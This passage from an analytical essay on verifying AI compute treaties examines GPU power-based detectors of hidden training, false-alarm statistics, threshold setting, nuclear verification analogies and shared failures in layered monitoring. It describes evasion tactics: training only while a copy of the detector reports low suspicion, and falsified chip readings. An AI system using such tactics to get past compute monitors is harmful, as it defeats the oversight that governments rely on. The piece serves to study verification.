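Rahman and Tajdari tested their detector on 537 harmless runs. Even if it had raised no false alarms, the test could only have shown a false-positive rate below 3/537, or 0.56 per cent. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a verifier would need about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

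Making 30,000 test cases different from one another would be much harder than finding the machine time to run them. Rahman and Tajdari's runs took five minutes of chip time on average, so 30,000 would need about 2,500 chip-hours. But their 537 harmless runs covered fewer than 60 kinds of work, and repeating the same simulation mostly repeats the same test. To estimate how often the detector would misjudge a new kind of work, the tester has to count kinds of work rather than runs. A perfect score on 60 kinds would show only that this rate is below about 5 per cent.

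The rule also gives an upper bound on false alarms per hour. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a current probe on an H200 and built a detector that learns only what the operator's declared work looks like and flags anything different. It judges five-second windows and raises an alarm when it flags three out of five consecutive windows. The detector raised no alarms in 0.475 hours while the chip was generating text as declared. The upper bound is 3/0.475, or 6.3 false alarms an hour, so half an hour without a false alarm is compatible with a rate of one every ten minutes.

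Kimpson monitored the idle chip for longer and got one false alarm in 8.35 hours. With one false alarm, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, which gives an upper bound of about 0.6 false alarms an hour. To show that a detector causes fewer than one false alarm per chip per year, a tester would need three years without a false alarm on one chip, or a little over a day on 1,000 chips. Testing many chips at once saves time only if their false alarms are independent. If a thousand chips are doing the same job, the detector might raise no false alarms until the job changes, and then raise one for every chip.

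### What changes outside the laboratory

The 3/*n* rule accounts for chance in the test results, but not for differences between the test cases and the cases the detector is later used on. A verifier would face several kinds of difference.

A detector may make more mistakes on hardware it wasn't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari's detector worked on an unfamiliar GPU model after being trained on eight others. When it was trained on only one consumer chip, it was often right less than half the time on data-centre chips, which is worse than tossing a coin. Nvidia made all nine GPU models, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work on chips from Google or Huawei. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded data from only one GPU, an H200.

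A detector can make even more errors on new workloads. Kimpson ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on fresh recordings of an H200. The version whose training data included disguised training runs flagged 100 per cent of the windows in which the chip was reading users' prompts, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The version trained only on undisguised work flagged 2.4 per cent of them, but missed every window of one kind of hidden training. Kimpson points out that a verifier could not have told from either version which result to expect. The prompt-reading windows all came from one run, and Kimpson's equipment sampled the current differently, which may explain part of the failure. But a verifier that changed its equipment could have the same problem.

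Laboratory datasets also leave out a lot of normal activity. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once as a gap in their own tests, yet a commercial data centre running inference spends much of its time doing this.

Kimpson's detector avoids some of this because it needs no examples of training, but it does need recordings of everything the operator is allowed to do. With recordings spread over several days, it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of text generation windows and 0.1 per cent of idle windows. In a rougher check, Kimpson used only a few minutes of text generation from one day as the reference. That version flagged 11 per cent of the rest of the same run and 29 per cent of text generation on other days, though the chip was doing the same work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

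This detector was also in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time on harmless non-AI work that nobody had declared. Those alarms are correct under a rule that requires operators to declare everything. All of them would be false in the invented example, where only undeclared large training runs are violations, so a false-alarm rate measured under one rule doesn't hold under the other.

A low false alarm rate can be a sign that the detector is broken. Kimpson reproduced an innocent mistake in which the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle time but the recordings the monitor learned from did not. This pushed the threshold so high that the monitor raised no false alarms, but it also missed all 188 hidden episodes of training that the properly calibrated monitor had caught. A verifier can find such a fault by testing the monitor on known training. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17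 per cent of undisguised training, while the working one flagged all of it. The verifier should repeat this test throughout the monitor's use, preferably with training that is hard to tell from permitted work, because Kimpson found other faults that left the monitor able to catch obvious training but not hidden training.

Another difference is that a treaty verifier may receive tampered readings, whereas Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chip's readings haven't been falsified. On one desktop computer, they compared the chip's reported power with a meter at the wall socket. In undisguised runs, the wall reading rose by about 0.97 watts for every extra watt the chip reported. This is good evidence that a chip measures its own power well when nobody has tampered with it, but it doesn't show what a dishonest operator's chip would report. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs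 for AI Governance*, notes that current GPUs offer few readings that an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced adversary can modify the chips. Tampering mostly causes misses, but it may also cause false alarms indirectly, because a verifier that fears tampering will suspect any gap in the readings, including one caused by a faulty cable.

The largest gap is between a chip and a whole facility. Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight GPUs at once, while a large training run may use tens of thousands. A verifier watching from outside might know only the facility's total power use. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, but the size of the load alone doesn't identify the site as an AI facility.

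For this reason, Kimpson and colleagues looked for a pulse in the power draw. They had to simulate the power data because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. They took the training part of the simulation from published work and built the inference part themselves, without checking it against measured data. They also list harmless loads that might produce a similar pulse, such as inference on large batches, a non-AI program that repeats a cycle, or the chips' own power management. On one real GPU, they found that power management produced a rhythm within the range their detector searches.

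The 2,000 simulated harmless days did not include these loads. A data centre with one of them might set off the detector every day, even though the simulated rate suggests a false alarm about once in 700 days. An average over many facilities could hide this, because most operators would never be accused while one was accused constantly. Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from each facility's own readings, taken while no training is running. The verifier would probably need inspectors on site during the recording, since it could not yet rely on the detector to confirm that nobody was training.

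## Setting the alarm threshold and forecasting the number of alarms

After testers have measured a detector's errors, someone has to set the alarm threshold. Rahman and Tajdari's detector estimates the probability that a chip is training a model, so its user can move the threshold without rebuilding the detector. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to set the threshold low and accept extra false alarms, and a cloud provider to set it high to avoid bothering its customers.

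### Overlapping readings

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists worked out in the 1950s for radar and hearing, describes this choice. A detector's scores vary among harmless jobs and among violations. A plot of how often each score occurs has one curve for harmless jobs and another, further to the right, for violations. Where the curves overlap, a score could have come from either kind of job.

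Suppose that the scores of harmless jobs and the scores of violations form bell curves of the same width, and that the average for violations is three standard deviations higher than the average for harmless jobs. (The standard deviation measures spread. About two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its middle.) If the verifier sets the threshold 1.88 standard deviations above the average for harmless jobs, 3 per cent of harmless jobs will exceed it. The same threshold is 1.12 standard deviations below the average for violations, so 87 per cent of violations will exceed it. Raising the threshold reduces both percentages.

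| Threshold (standard deviations above the average harmless job) | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.88 | 3% | 87% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 24% |

The verifier can reduce both kinds of error at once only by moving the curves apart or narrowing them, which requires a better instrument, more data or a rule that excludes the lookalikes.

The trade-off would vanish if the curves didn't overlap, because a threshold in the gap between them would never be wrong. Laboratory tests have come close to this separation with undisguised work on familiar chips. But a verifier can't count on it, because a cheat can partly control how violations score. In the last round of their tests, Rahman and Tajdari let the cheat run a copy of the detector. The cheat trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30 per cent, and switched to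 other work whenever it rose higher. Tactics like this evaded the existing detector up to 94 per cent of the time, until the researchers retrained it on examples of those tactics.

The verifier therefore has a good reason to keep its exact threshold secret, but an accused state then can't check that the verifier applied the same threshold to everyone.

Disguising training also has drawbacks for the cheat. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. A cheat can spread that energy over a longer period or do less training, but can't eliminate it. This should keep the curves further apart for a huge training run, where the delay would be a serious problem, than for a small one.

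### Why most alarms would be false

In the invented example, 10 of the 100,000 jobs a year are violations. If the verifier takes one reading of each job and gets the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured:

- real alarms: 98.9% of 10, or about 10;
- false alarms: 3.06% of 99,990, or about 3,060;
- share of alarms that are real: 9.9 / (9.9 + 3,060), or about 0.3%.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

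odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a violation than if there is none. For an alarm from this detector it is 98.9 / 3.06, or about 32. The odds of a violation were about 1 to 10,000 before the alarm, so they are about 1 to 310 afterwards. The alarm is quite strong evidence, but violations are so rare that one is still unlikely after an alarm.

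Half the alarms would be real if the likelihood ratio were about 10,000. With the detection rate still at 98.9 per cent, that would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, but raising the threshold would also lower the detection rate. If the detector's scores followed bell curves, which nobody has shown, its error rates would imply that the average scores for violations and for innocent activity were about 4.2 standard deviations apart. The verifier would then have to raise the threshold until the false-positive rate was about 1 in 16,000, and would detect 63 per cent of violations. Each year it would get about six real alarms and six false ones, and miss about four violations. Many governments would presumably prefer that to 3,070 alarms.

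The number of false alarms is easier to forecast than the share of alarms that are real, because it depends almost entirely on the harmless jobs, which the verifier can count and test. If each alarm took two working days to check, 3,070 alarms would occupy about 28 people for a year. The share that are real depends on the base rate of violations, which the verifier doesn't know. If there were 100 violations a year instead of 10, about 3 per cent of alarms would be real. If there were only one, about 0.03 per cent would be.

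If an agreement deters cheating, there will be fewer violations to detect, so a larger share of its alarms will be false. After several years of only false alarms, an official might reasonably conclude that the detector was useless, that nobody was cheating, or that cheaters were evading it, but could not tell which was true from the alarms alone.

### Testing the same chip all day

The calculation above underestimates the number of false alarms because it assumes one reading for each job. Rahman and Tajdari's detector checks 5,760 overlapping windows per chip per day and raises about 176 false alarms a day on harmless work, or roughly seven an hour. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would have about 1.8 million false alarms a day.

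If the verifier judged each window separately, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2.1 million to hold false alarms to one per chip per year. The researchers' whole test contained 26,496 windows, far too few to confirm such a rate.

A sensible verifier would combine the windows instead of reacting to each one. If it averages four readings whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is half that of a single reading, so the bell curves go from three standard deviations apart to six. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the detection rate rises from 24 to 99 per cent.

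The errors in neighbouring windows are unlikely to be independent. In Rahman and Tajdari's scheme, each window shares half its readings with the next. More importantly, a weather program that looks like training at nine in the morning will probably still look like training at noon. If every pair of readings has a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* of them multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by

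ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*.

The second term shrinks as the verifier takes more readings, but ρ stays the same. With a correlation of 0.5, the detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent are much lower.

| Readings averaged | Detection rate, independent errors | Detection rate, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 99% | 53% |
| Unlimited | approaches 100% | approaches 70% |

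The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, deals with the same problem. Its safeguards glossary distinguishes random error, which inspectors can reduce by repeating a measurement, from systematic error, which repetition can't reduce because it stays the same throughout a series of measurements. To find a systematic error, inspectors have to measure a standard whose true value they already know. For a chip, the equivalent standard would be a known job that resembles the suspected one.

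### Choosing a threshold by cost

The verifier can choose among the possible thresholds if it can say how bad each kind of mistake would be. Raising an alarm risks the cost of a false alarm if the inspected party is complying, and staying silent risks the cost of a miss if it isn't. The verifier should therefore raise the alarm when

probability of violation × cost of a miss > probability of compliance × cost of a false alarm,

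where both probabilities take the new evidence into account. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of those two probabilities equals the ratio before the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Substituting that and rearranging gives a threshold for the evidence itself:

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × probability of compliance) / (cost of a miss × probability of violation).

The probabilities on the right are from before the evidence arrived. In the invented example, they are 0.9999 for compliance and 0.0001 for violation.

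Suppose a verifier is deciding whether to open a confidential inquiry, and the prior probability of a violation is 0.0001. If investigating an innocent operator does 1 unit of harm and failing to investigate a real violation does 1,000, the verifier should investigate when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 × 0.9999) / (1,000 × 0.0001), which is about 10. Evidence that only just meets this threshold leaves the probability of a violation at about 0.1 per cent, so the verifier should expect to investigate many innocent operators.

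Suppose that publicly accusing an innocent state does five times as much harm as failing to accuse a guilty one. The likelihood ratio must then exceed (5 × 0.9999) / (1 × 0.0001), or about 50,000, which corresponds to a probability of violation of 83 per cent. The harm figures are invented, and governments would argue about them, but any plausible figures would put the two thresholds far apart.

An alarm from Rahman and Tajdari's detector, with its likelihood ratio of about 32, would justify an inquiry, but the inquiry would have to strengthen the evidence by a factor of about 1,500 to justify an accusation. A verifier that used a single detector for both decisions would get poor results. With the bell curves three standard deviations apart, the threshold for an inquiry gives a false-positive rate of 1.2 per cent and a detection rate of 77 per cent. The threshold for an accusation gives a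 false-positive rate of about 1 in 6 million, but detects fewer than 2 per cent of violations.

The verifier has to apply the rule to each reading, because some alarms are stronger evidence than others. In the bell-curve example, with the threshold set for a 3 per cent false-positive rate, alarms as a group have a likelihood ratio of 29, but a reading exactly at the threshold has a ratio of only 3. Under the rule for inquiries, the verifier should ignore that reading, even though the average alarm deserves attention.

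### One false alarm in a hundred

The IAEA has used thresholds like these for decades. A plant that processes uranium or plutonium in bulk keeps accounts of what comes in, what goes out and what is in stock. At the end of each accounting period, the IAEA compares these accounts with the measurements. The difference is called material unaccounted for, and it is rarely exactly zero because no measurement is perfect.

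The IAEA estimates the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce. It typically treats the difference as statistically significant if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero, depending on how many false alarms the agency will accept. If the errors follow a bell curve, the difference at an honest plant would exceed two standard deviations about 4.6 per cent of the time and three about 0.3 per cent. The glossary says that the false-alarm probability is generally kept small, for example 1 per cent, to limit the number of discrepancies, because inspectors have to investigate every one.

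At the same false-alarm probability, a test detects a given theft less often when measurement error is larger. Suppose a small plant's measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. If the IAEA tests only for losses and accepts a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent, the threshold is about 4.7 kilograms, and the test detects a theft of 6 kilograms 75 per cent of the time. In a larger plant with a standard deviation of 6 kilograms, the threshold rises to 14 kilograms and the detection rate for the same theft falls to 9 per cent. The glossary lists a way to cheat that exploits this uncertainty, in which a state removes material, records the removal in its accounts as a loss, and hopes that the uncertainty is large enough to hide it.

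The IAEA also plans openly for misses when inspectors check a sample of containers rather than all of them. Its common settings for the desired detection probability are 20, 50 and 90 per cent. The number of containers to check is

*N* × (1 − β<sup>1/*D*</sup>),

rounded up, where *N* is the number of containers, *D* is the smallest number the state would have to tamper with, and β is the accepted probability of a miss. For 1,000 containers and 10 tampered ones, inspectors would check 23, 67 or 206 containers, depending on the setting. The formula assumes that they always recognise a tampered container when they measure one. A verifier counting chips in a data centre could use the same formula, with the same assumption.

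A false-alarm probability of 1 per cent is tolerable in nuclear accounting because the IAEA applies it to whole accounting periods. A plant that closes its books once a year can expect one false alarm in a century. A chip with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per window would produce 58 false alarms a day.

The 1 per cent false alarm rate is a target for the test, not an observed rate. The error estimates it is based on exclude mistakes such as a clerk miscopying a number, so the true rate is probably higher. The IAEA can base its estimates on a long history of paired measurements by operators and inspectors, which an AI verifier would lack at the start.

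### Earthquakes and medical isotopes

The network that monitors for nuclear tests has a much larger record of alarms. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its organisation in Vienna already runs stations around the world that pick up tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. A program groups signals from different stations into a list of possible events, which analysts then correct.

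The analysts' reviewed bulletin listed 815,005 events between 2000 and 2024, according to Ali and Alamneh. The only known nuclear tests in that period were North Korea's six, a base rate of about 1 in 136,000, which is lower than in the invented example. An accusation after every event would have been false almost every time. The network instead publishes a list of events and leaves member states to decide whether any of them was a nuclear test.

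In the year to July 2019, about 56 per cent of the events on the program's automatic list had no match in the reviewed bulletin, and the list missed about 30 per cent of the events in the bulletin. The 56 per cent overstates the share of false alarms, because the bulletin excludes real events that too few stations detected. By Ali and Alamneh's totals, analysts accepted 1,019,870 events as real, and about a fifth of these never reached the bulletin.

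Since 2018, the data centre has also given its analysts a second automatic list, from a newer program that weighs probabilities. On the same comparison, about 53 per cent of the events it listed had no match, and it missed about 14 per cent of the events it should have listed. Both kinds of error fell because the newer program was better at telling events from noise. Moving a threshold could not have reduced both.

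When the engineers chose how much past data the newer program should learn from, they gave a false event a tenth of the weight of a missed one. That seems reasonable when a false event wastes some of an analyst's time and nobody outside the organisation hears about it. Even so, the number of events to review rises exponentially as the magnitude falls, so the organisation doesn't try to list the very smallest ones, and the threshold depends partly on how many hours the analysts can work.

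The automatic lists could improve further by treating a station's silence as evidence. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification* (2026) criticises the standard programs for mostly ignoring stations that detected nothing, even when those stations should have detected the event. If a station picks up 90 per cent of real events of a certain size and wrongly reports a signal 1 per cent of the time, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 10/99, which cuts the odds of a real event to about a tenth of their previous value. An AI verifier could use the same reasoning if a supposed training run had left no trace on the power meter.

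Radioactive xenon is harder to interpret. A nuclear explosion produces it, and the gas can leak from an underground test and drift for thousands of kilometres. Reactors release it too, but *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon* (Hoffman and Berg, 2018) identifies medical isotope production as the main source of the worldwide background. Producers irradiate uranium and then dissolve it, which releases the xenon.

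*Trends in worldwide background of CTBT-relevant xenon isotopes based on IMS data*, by Gheddou and Kalinowski, covers more than 80,000 measurements from 25 stations, which analysts reviewed between September 2012 and August 2018. About 47 per cent contained at least one of the relevant xenon isotopes. Analysts sort the samples into three levels, and 4 per cent fell into Level C, the level for unusual amounts. That is about one sample a day across the network.

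North Korea carried out four nuclear tests in those six years. Even if each had produced ten Level C samples, nearly 99 per cent of the roughly 3,200 in the record would have had other causes. Analysts use Level C only as a first screen, not as proof of an explosion.

Raising the threshold enough to filter out medical-isotope plants would also filter out many underground nuclear tests, because their releases of radioactive xenon overlap in size. A plant can release between about 10<sup>9</sup> and 10<sup>13</sup> becquerels a day (a becquerel is one atomic decay per second), while underground tests have released anything from less than 10<sup>9</sup> to about 10<sup>15</sup>. Gheddou and Kalinowski add that the proportions of the different isotopes are similar too.

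The background also varies with place and time. Stations in Cameroon, Tahiti and Panama have clean air, while those in Stockholm, Freiburg and Darwin are downwind of medical isotope producers. When a Canadian reactor at Chalk River stopped making medical isotopes in late 2016, readings fell at stations in Virginia and Newfoundland. A threshold that suited Virginia in 2015 was therefore too high by 2017, although neither the instrument nor the treaty had changed. AI monitoring will probably have the same problem, since the ordinary work of data centres changes much faster than the world's supply of medical isotopes.

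The most promising way to reduce false alarms from xenon is to measure what medical isotope plants release from their chimneys, calculate how much of it the wind carries to each monitoring station, and subtract that amount from the station's readings. In one exercise, this worked to within 10 to 15 per cent. The method resembles requiring data centres to declare their harmless work, and it likewise depends on operators being willing to share their data.

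Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the test-ban network, and says that they detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted. This is some evidence that the systems rarely miss violations, but the sample is small. The test-ban network detected all six North Korean tests, but a network with a detection rate of only 61 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of detecting all six. North Korea also announced its tests, so they reveal little about how well the network would detect a test that a state was trying to hide. Nor does a record without known misses show how many false alarms the systems raised.

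### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

When the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, their instruments could not always distinguish a bomb from an earthquake. In 1958, scientists from eight countries estimated that seismologists would be unable to tell between 20 and 100 continental earthquakes a year from deep underground explosions of about five kilotons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* They proposed that inspectors visit the site of each suspicious event.

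Negotiators then argued about how many visits to allow. A limit on visits works like an alarm threshold, because the fewer visits are allowed, the more suspicious an event must look to justify one. According to a chronology in TIME, the United States suggested 20 visits a year in 1960, and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the following year, saying that the West wanted inspections only to send in spies. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

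Seven visits would have given inspectors a better chance of finding a secret test than three. Suppose there were 20 unidentified events a year on Soviet territory and one was a secret test. If inspectors picked events at random, they would have a 35 per cent chance of visiting the test site with seven visits and a 15 per cent chance with three. If three of the 20 events were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 75 per cent with seven visits and 40 per cent with three. Inspectors would do better if they could pick out the most suspicious events, and worse if they reached the right place and found nothing.

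No seismologist could say whether 35 per cent was enough, because a count of unidentified events doesn't determine what fraction of them inspectors need to visit. The American side still tried to tie its figure to the science. In talks in January 1963, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko complained that the United States still linked the number of inspections to the number of unidentified events, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. The department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections were necessary. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson reported that advances in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections appear unwarranted.

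Daley (2026) concludes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The negotiators never agreed on a number, though they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Counting only the tests that a ban might have missed leaves out all the tests that went ahead because there was no ban.

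Daley takes his general argument from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose doctoral thesis was *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*. As he summarises it, the known limits of instruments and the measurable rates of false alarms only narrow the range of reasonable positions. Politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and that determines whether they call the verification adequate.

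Supporters and opponents of a treaty can also exploit uncertainty about how well a violation could be hidden. A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, which would make its signal look more like that of a harmless event. Nobody knew how much more, because it depended on the rock, the digging and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed that everything would go well for the cheat and concluded that the treaty was unverifiable, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training, where it will always be possible to imagine a secret run slightly too small to detect.

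He recommends testing the detectors jointly before governments settle on their positions, with agreed assumptions about the cheating, disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. Such tests could establish where the curves lie, but not how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, a question Gallagher assigns to politics.

Governments sometimes let experts choose an acceptable false-alarm rate. An advisory group proposed the IAEA's numerical goals, including its false-alarm probability, in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research organisation. The group called them provisional guidelines rather than requirements, and the IAEA accepted them as such and later added them to its glossary. Leaving the choice to experts probably made it easier to agree on a number, but the experts were still making a judgement about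 acceptable risk.

The cost rule can at least make such judgements explicit, because it can also be used to work backwards from a threshold to the judgement behind it. If 1 job in 10,000 is a violation, someone who wants the verifier to investigate every alarm with a likelihood ratio of 32 must believe that missing a violation is at least 310 times as bad as a needless inquiry. A state that expects to be investigated may put the figure at 50, because each inquiry exposes its secrets to foreigners. The two sides could accept every measurement of the detector and still disagree about the threshold, but they would know that the disagreement came from this figure.

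## Combining detectors without building in shared failures

An alarm from Rahman and Tajdari's detector has a likelihood ratio of about 32, while the hypothetical accusation required about 50,000. A verifier could try to close that gap by adding detectors. If each new one were as good as the first and made its mistakes independently, their likelihood ratios would multiply, and simultaneous alarms from four detectors in total would be enough. But detectors that share a weakness can all raise a false alarm at the same time.

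### Layers of verification

Wasil and colleagues think none of their ten methods is foolproof, so they suggest combining them on the "Swiss cheese" model. Each method is like a slice with holes, and if a violation gets through a hole in one slice, the next should stop it.

Baker and colleagues develop this into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could verify the whole agreement without the other layers. Each layer therefore has to check declarations, look for undeclared computing, and test whether the declared work obeyed the rules.

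A cheat has to get past only one of these checks. Suppose the layers together catch 95 per cent of false declarations, 90 per cent of undeclared work in known data centres and 40 per cent of hidden data centres. The average is 75 per cent, but a sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre and face a 40 per cent chance of being caught, and another network tap in a known data centre wouldn't raise that chance.

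Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which is true of the instruments but less so of what they rely on. The three technical layers all compare their readings with the same declaration, so a clerk who entered the wrong figure could set off all three. Network taps and sensors might both send their data to the same trusted cluster, a small group of computers that the two sides secure together, and a bug there could affect both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on someone who knows about the violation and is either willing to reveal it or bad at lying.

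A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or event makes several safeguards fail together. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid, and engineers considered it impossible to lose all three. In 1989, the tail engine of one DC-10 broke apart, and the fragments disabled all three systems.

### One event that sets off two detectors

Suppose a verifier has two detectors, each with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, requiring both to raise an alarm gives

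- a detection rate of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent;
- a false-positive rate of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent.

Accepting an alarm from either one gives

- a detection rate of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99 per cent;
- a false-positive rate of 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2 per cent.

Now suppose a harmless event sets off both detectors in 0.5 per cent of harmless cases. If one detector reads a site's power meter and the other measures its heat from a satellite, the event might be a heatwave that makes the cooling system work harder. Each detector still has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, so testing either one alone would show nothing unusual. The table applies several rules to the 99,990 harmless jobs in the invented example.

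| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection rate | False alarms a year, independent errors | False alarms a year, with the shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 99% | 1,990 | 1,497 |
| Both of two | 81% | 10 | 502 |
| Any two of three | 97% | 30 | 507 |
| All of three | 73% | 0.1 | 500 |

If the detectors' errors are independent, requiring two out of three to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed violations than using one detector. With the shared event, which sets off all the detectors, no rule that requires agreement can get the false-positive rate below 0.5 per cent. Adding a third detector that reacts to the same event, and requiring all three to agree, only makes the verifier miss more violations.

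The shared event also makes additional alarms weaker evidence. Alarms from two independent detectors have a combined likelihood ratio of 90 × 90, or 8,100. With the shared event, the ratio is about 161, less than double that of a single alarm. A third alarm lowers it to 146, because the shared event always sets off all three detectors and a real violation often doesn't. An official who saw three detectors agree would probably feel surer than one who saw two, even though the evidence is slightly weaker.

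Two detectors can also miss violations for the same reason. If 5 per cent of violations take a form that neither can detect, the combined detection rate can't exceed 95 per cent, even when an alarm from either one counts as a detection.

Counting votes also wastes information, because a detector's silence is evidence too, as it was with the seismic stations. An alarm from one detector and silence from the other have a combined likelihood ratio of 90 × 0.1/0.99, or about 9, just short of the 10 that justified a confidential inquiry. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the detectors' errors are independent. Otherwise, the verifier has to estimate how often each combination of alarms and silences occurs, which takes many more test cases.

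### Are some failures unavoidable?

Engineers can look for shared causes of failure and remove them one at a time, but Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued that in some systems they will never find them all. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) maintained that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, whatever anyone does to prevent them. Complexity lets parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. Tight coupling, as Borrie (2014) explains in *A Limit to Safety*, is a lack of slack, so that whatever happens to one part directly affects the next.

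Perrow called the result a "normal accident". In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he reserves the term for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because he thinks people could have prevented them. The theory therefore doesn't excuse careless design, and a disaster is evidence for it only if the people involved were careful.

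Some AI verification proposals would create tight coupling. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow themselves down unless they regularly receive confirmation that they are complying. If a cable failed and the confirmations stopped, thousands of chips might slow down together. The site's power use would then fall below what its operator had declared, and the power monitor would raise a second alarm because of the same cable. Baker and colleagues also mention a looser arrangement in which the verifier can see the confirmations being issued but can't withhold them. The verifier would lose one way of stopping a violation, but its mistakes could no longer shut anything down.

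Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared Perrow's theory with its main rival in *The Limits of Safety*, a 1993 study of American nuclear forces. Borrie reports that Sagan found these forces had every characteristic of an organisation prone to normal accidents. The evidence includes false warnings of Soviet attack and accidents with nuclear weapons. In 1961 a bomber dropped two nuclear bombs over North Carolina, and one began its detonation sequence. A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion after every other safety device failed.

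Sagan also argues in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that safeguards can cause failures, because each added precaution makes a system more complex and gives its operators false confidence. His example is from August 2007, when an American crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Nobody had checked what kind of missiles they were, because everyone assumed someone else would. The aircraft stood on runways for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require.

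*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that adding more guards at nuclear sites could increase the danger. The guards may all fail from the same cause, each may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

### The case for redundancy

The rival school studies organisations that might be expected to have disasters but seldom do. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, examined flight operations on aircraft carriers, which are dangerous, hurried and tightly coupled. Researchers in this tradition, who also studied air traffic control, attributed the good safety records to expertise, stable technical processes, a high priority on safety and close attention to small problems. They think that duplication can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, and that training and practice can prevent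 most of the accidents Perrow considered unavoidable.

This evidence may not apply to a new verification agency. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original studies covered units within larger organisations, and that these units weren't necessarily representative. A flight deck crew also does much the same work every day, while the programs in data centres are likely to change every few months, and so are the detectors that monitor them.

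The two schools can explain many of the same events. One can cite the switch that worked in 1961 as evidence that redundancy saves lives, and the other can cite the devices that failed as evidence that it mostly doesn't. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives a third explanation for why no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident. She credits designers who isolated the critical parts and relied on simple mechanical devices instead of software. If she is right, designers can often avoid complexity instead of managing it.

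The evidence is better on the narrower question of whether an extra monitor helps. In an experiment in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of watching an automated system, and expected no individual feedback, found 25 per cent fewer of its failures than people who worked alone. Even the combined results of a team were no better than those of one person. When team members expected individual feedback, they worked as carefully as people who worked alone, and teams again did better than one person. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can reduce security, including common failures.

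In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn accepts that such effects are real but replies that Sagan's argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no substantial benefit. That seems right for detectors too. In the table above, adding a second detector cut false alarms from 1,000 to about 500 despite the shared event. This reduction is useful, though far smaller than the one calculated by assuming the detectors were independent.

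### Faults that designers build in

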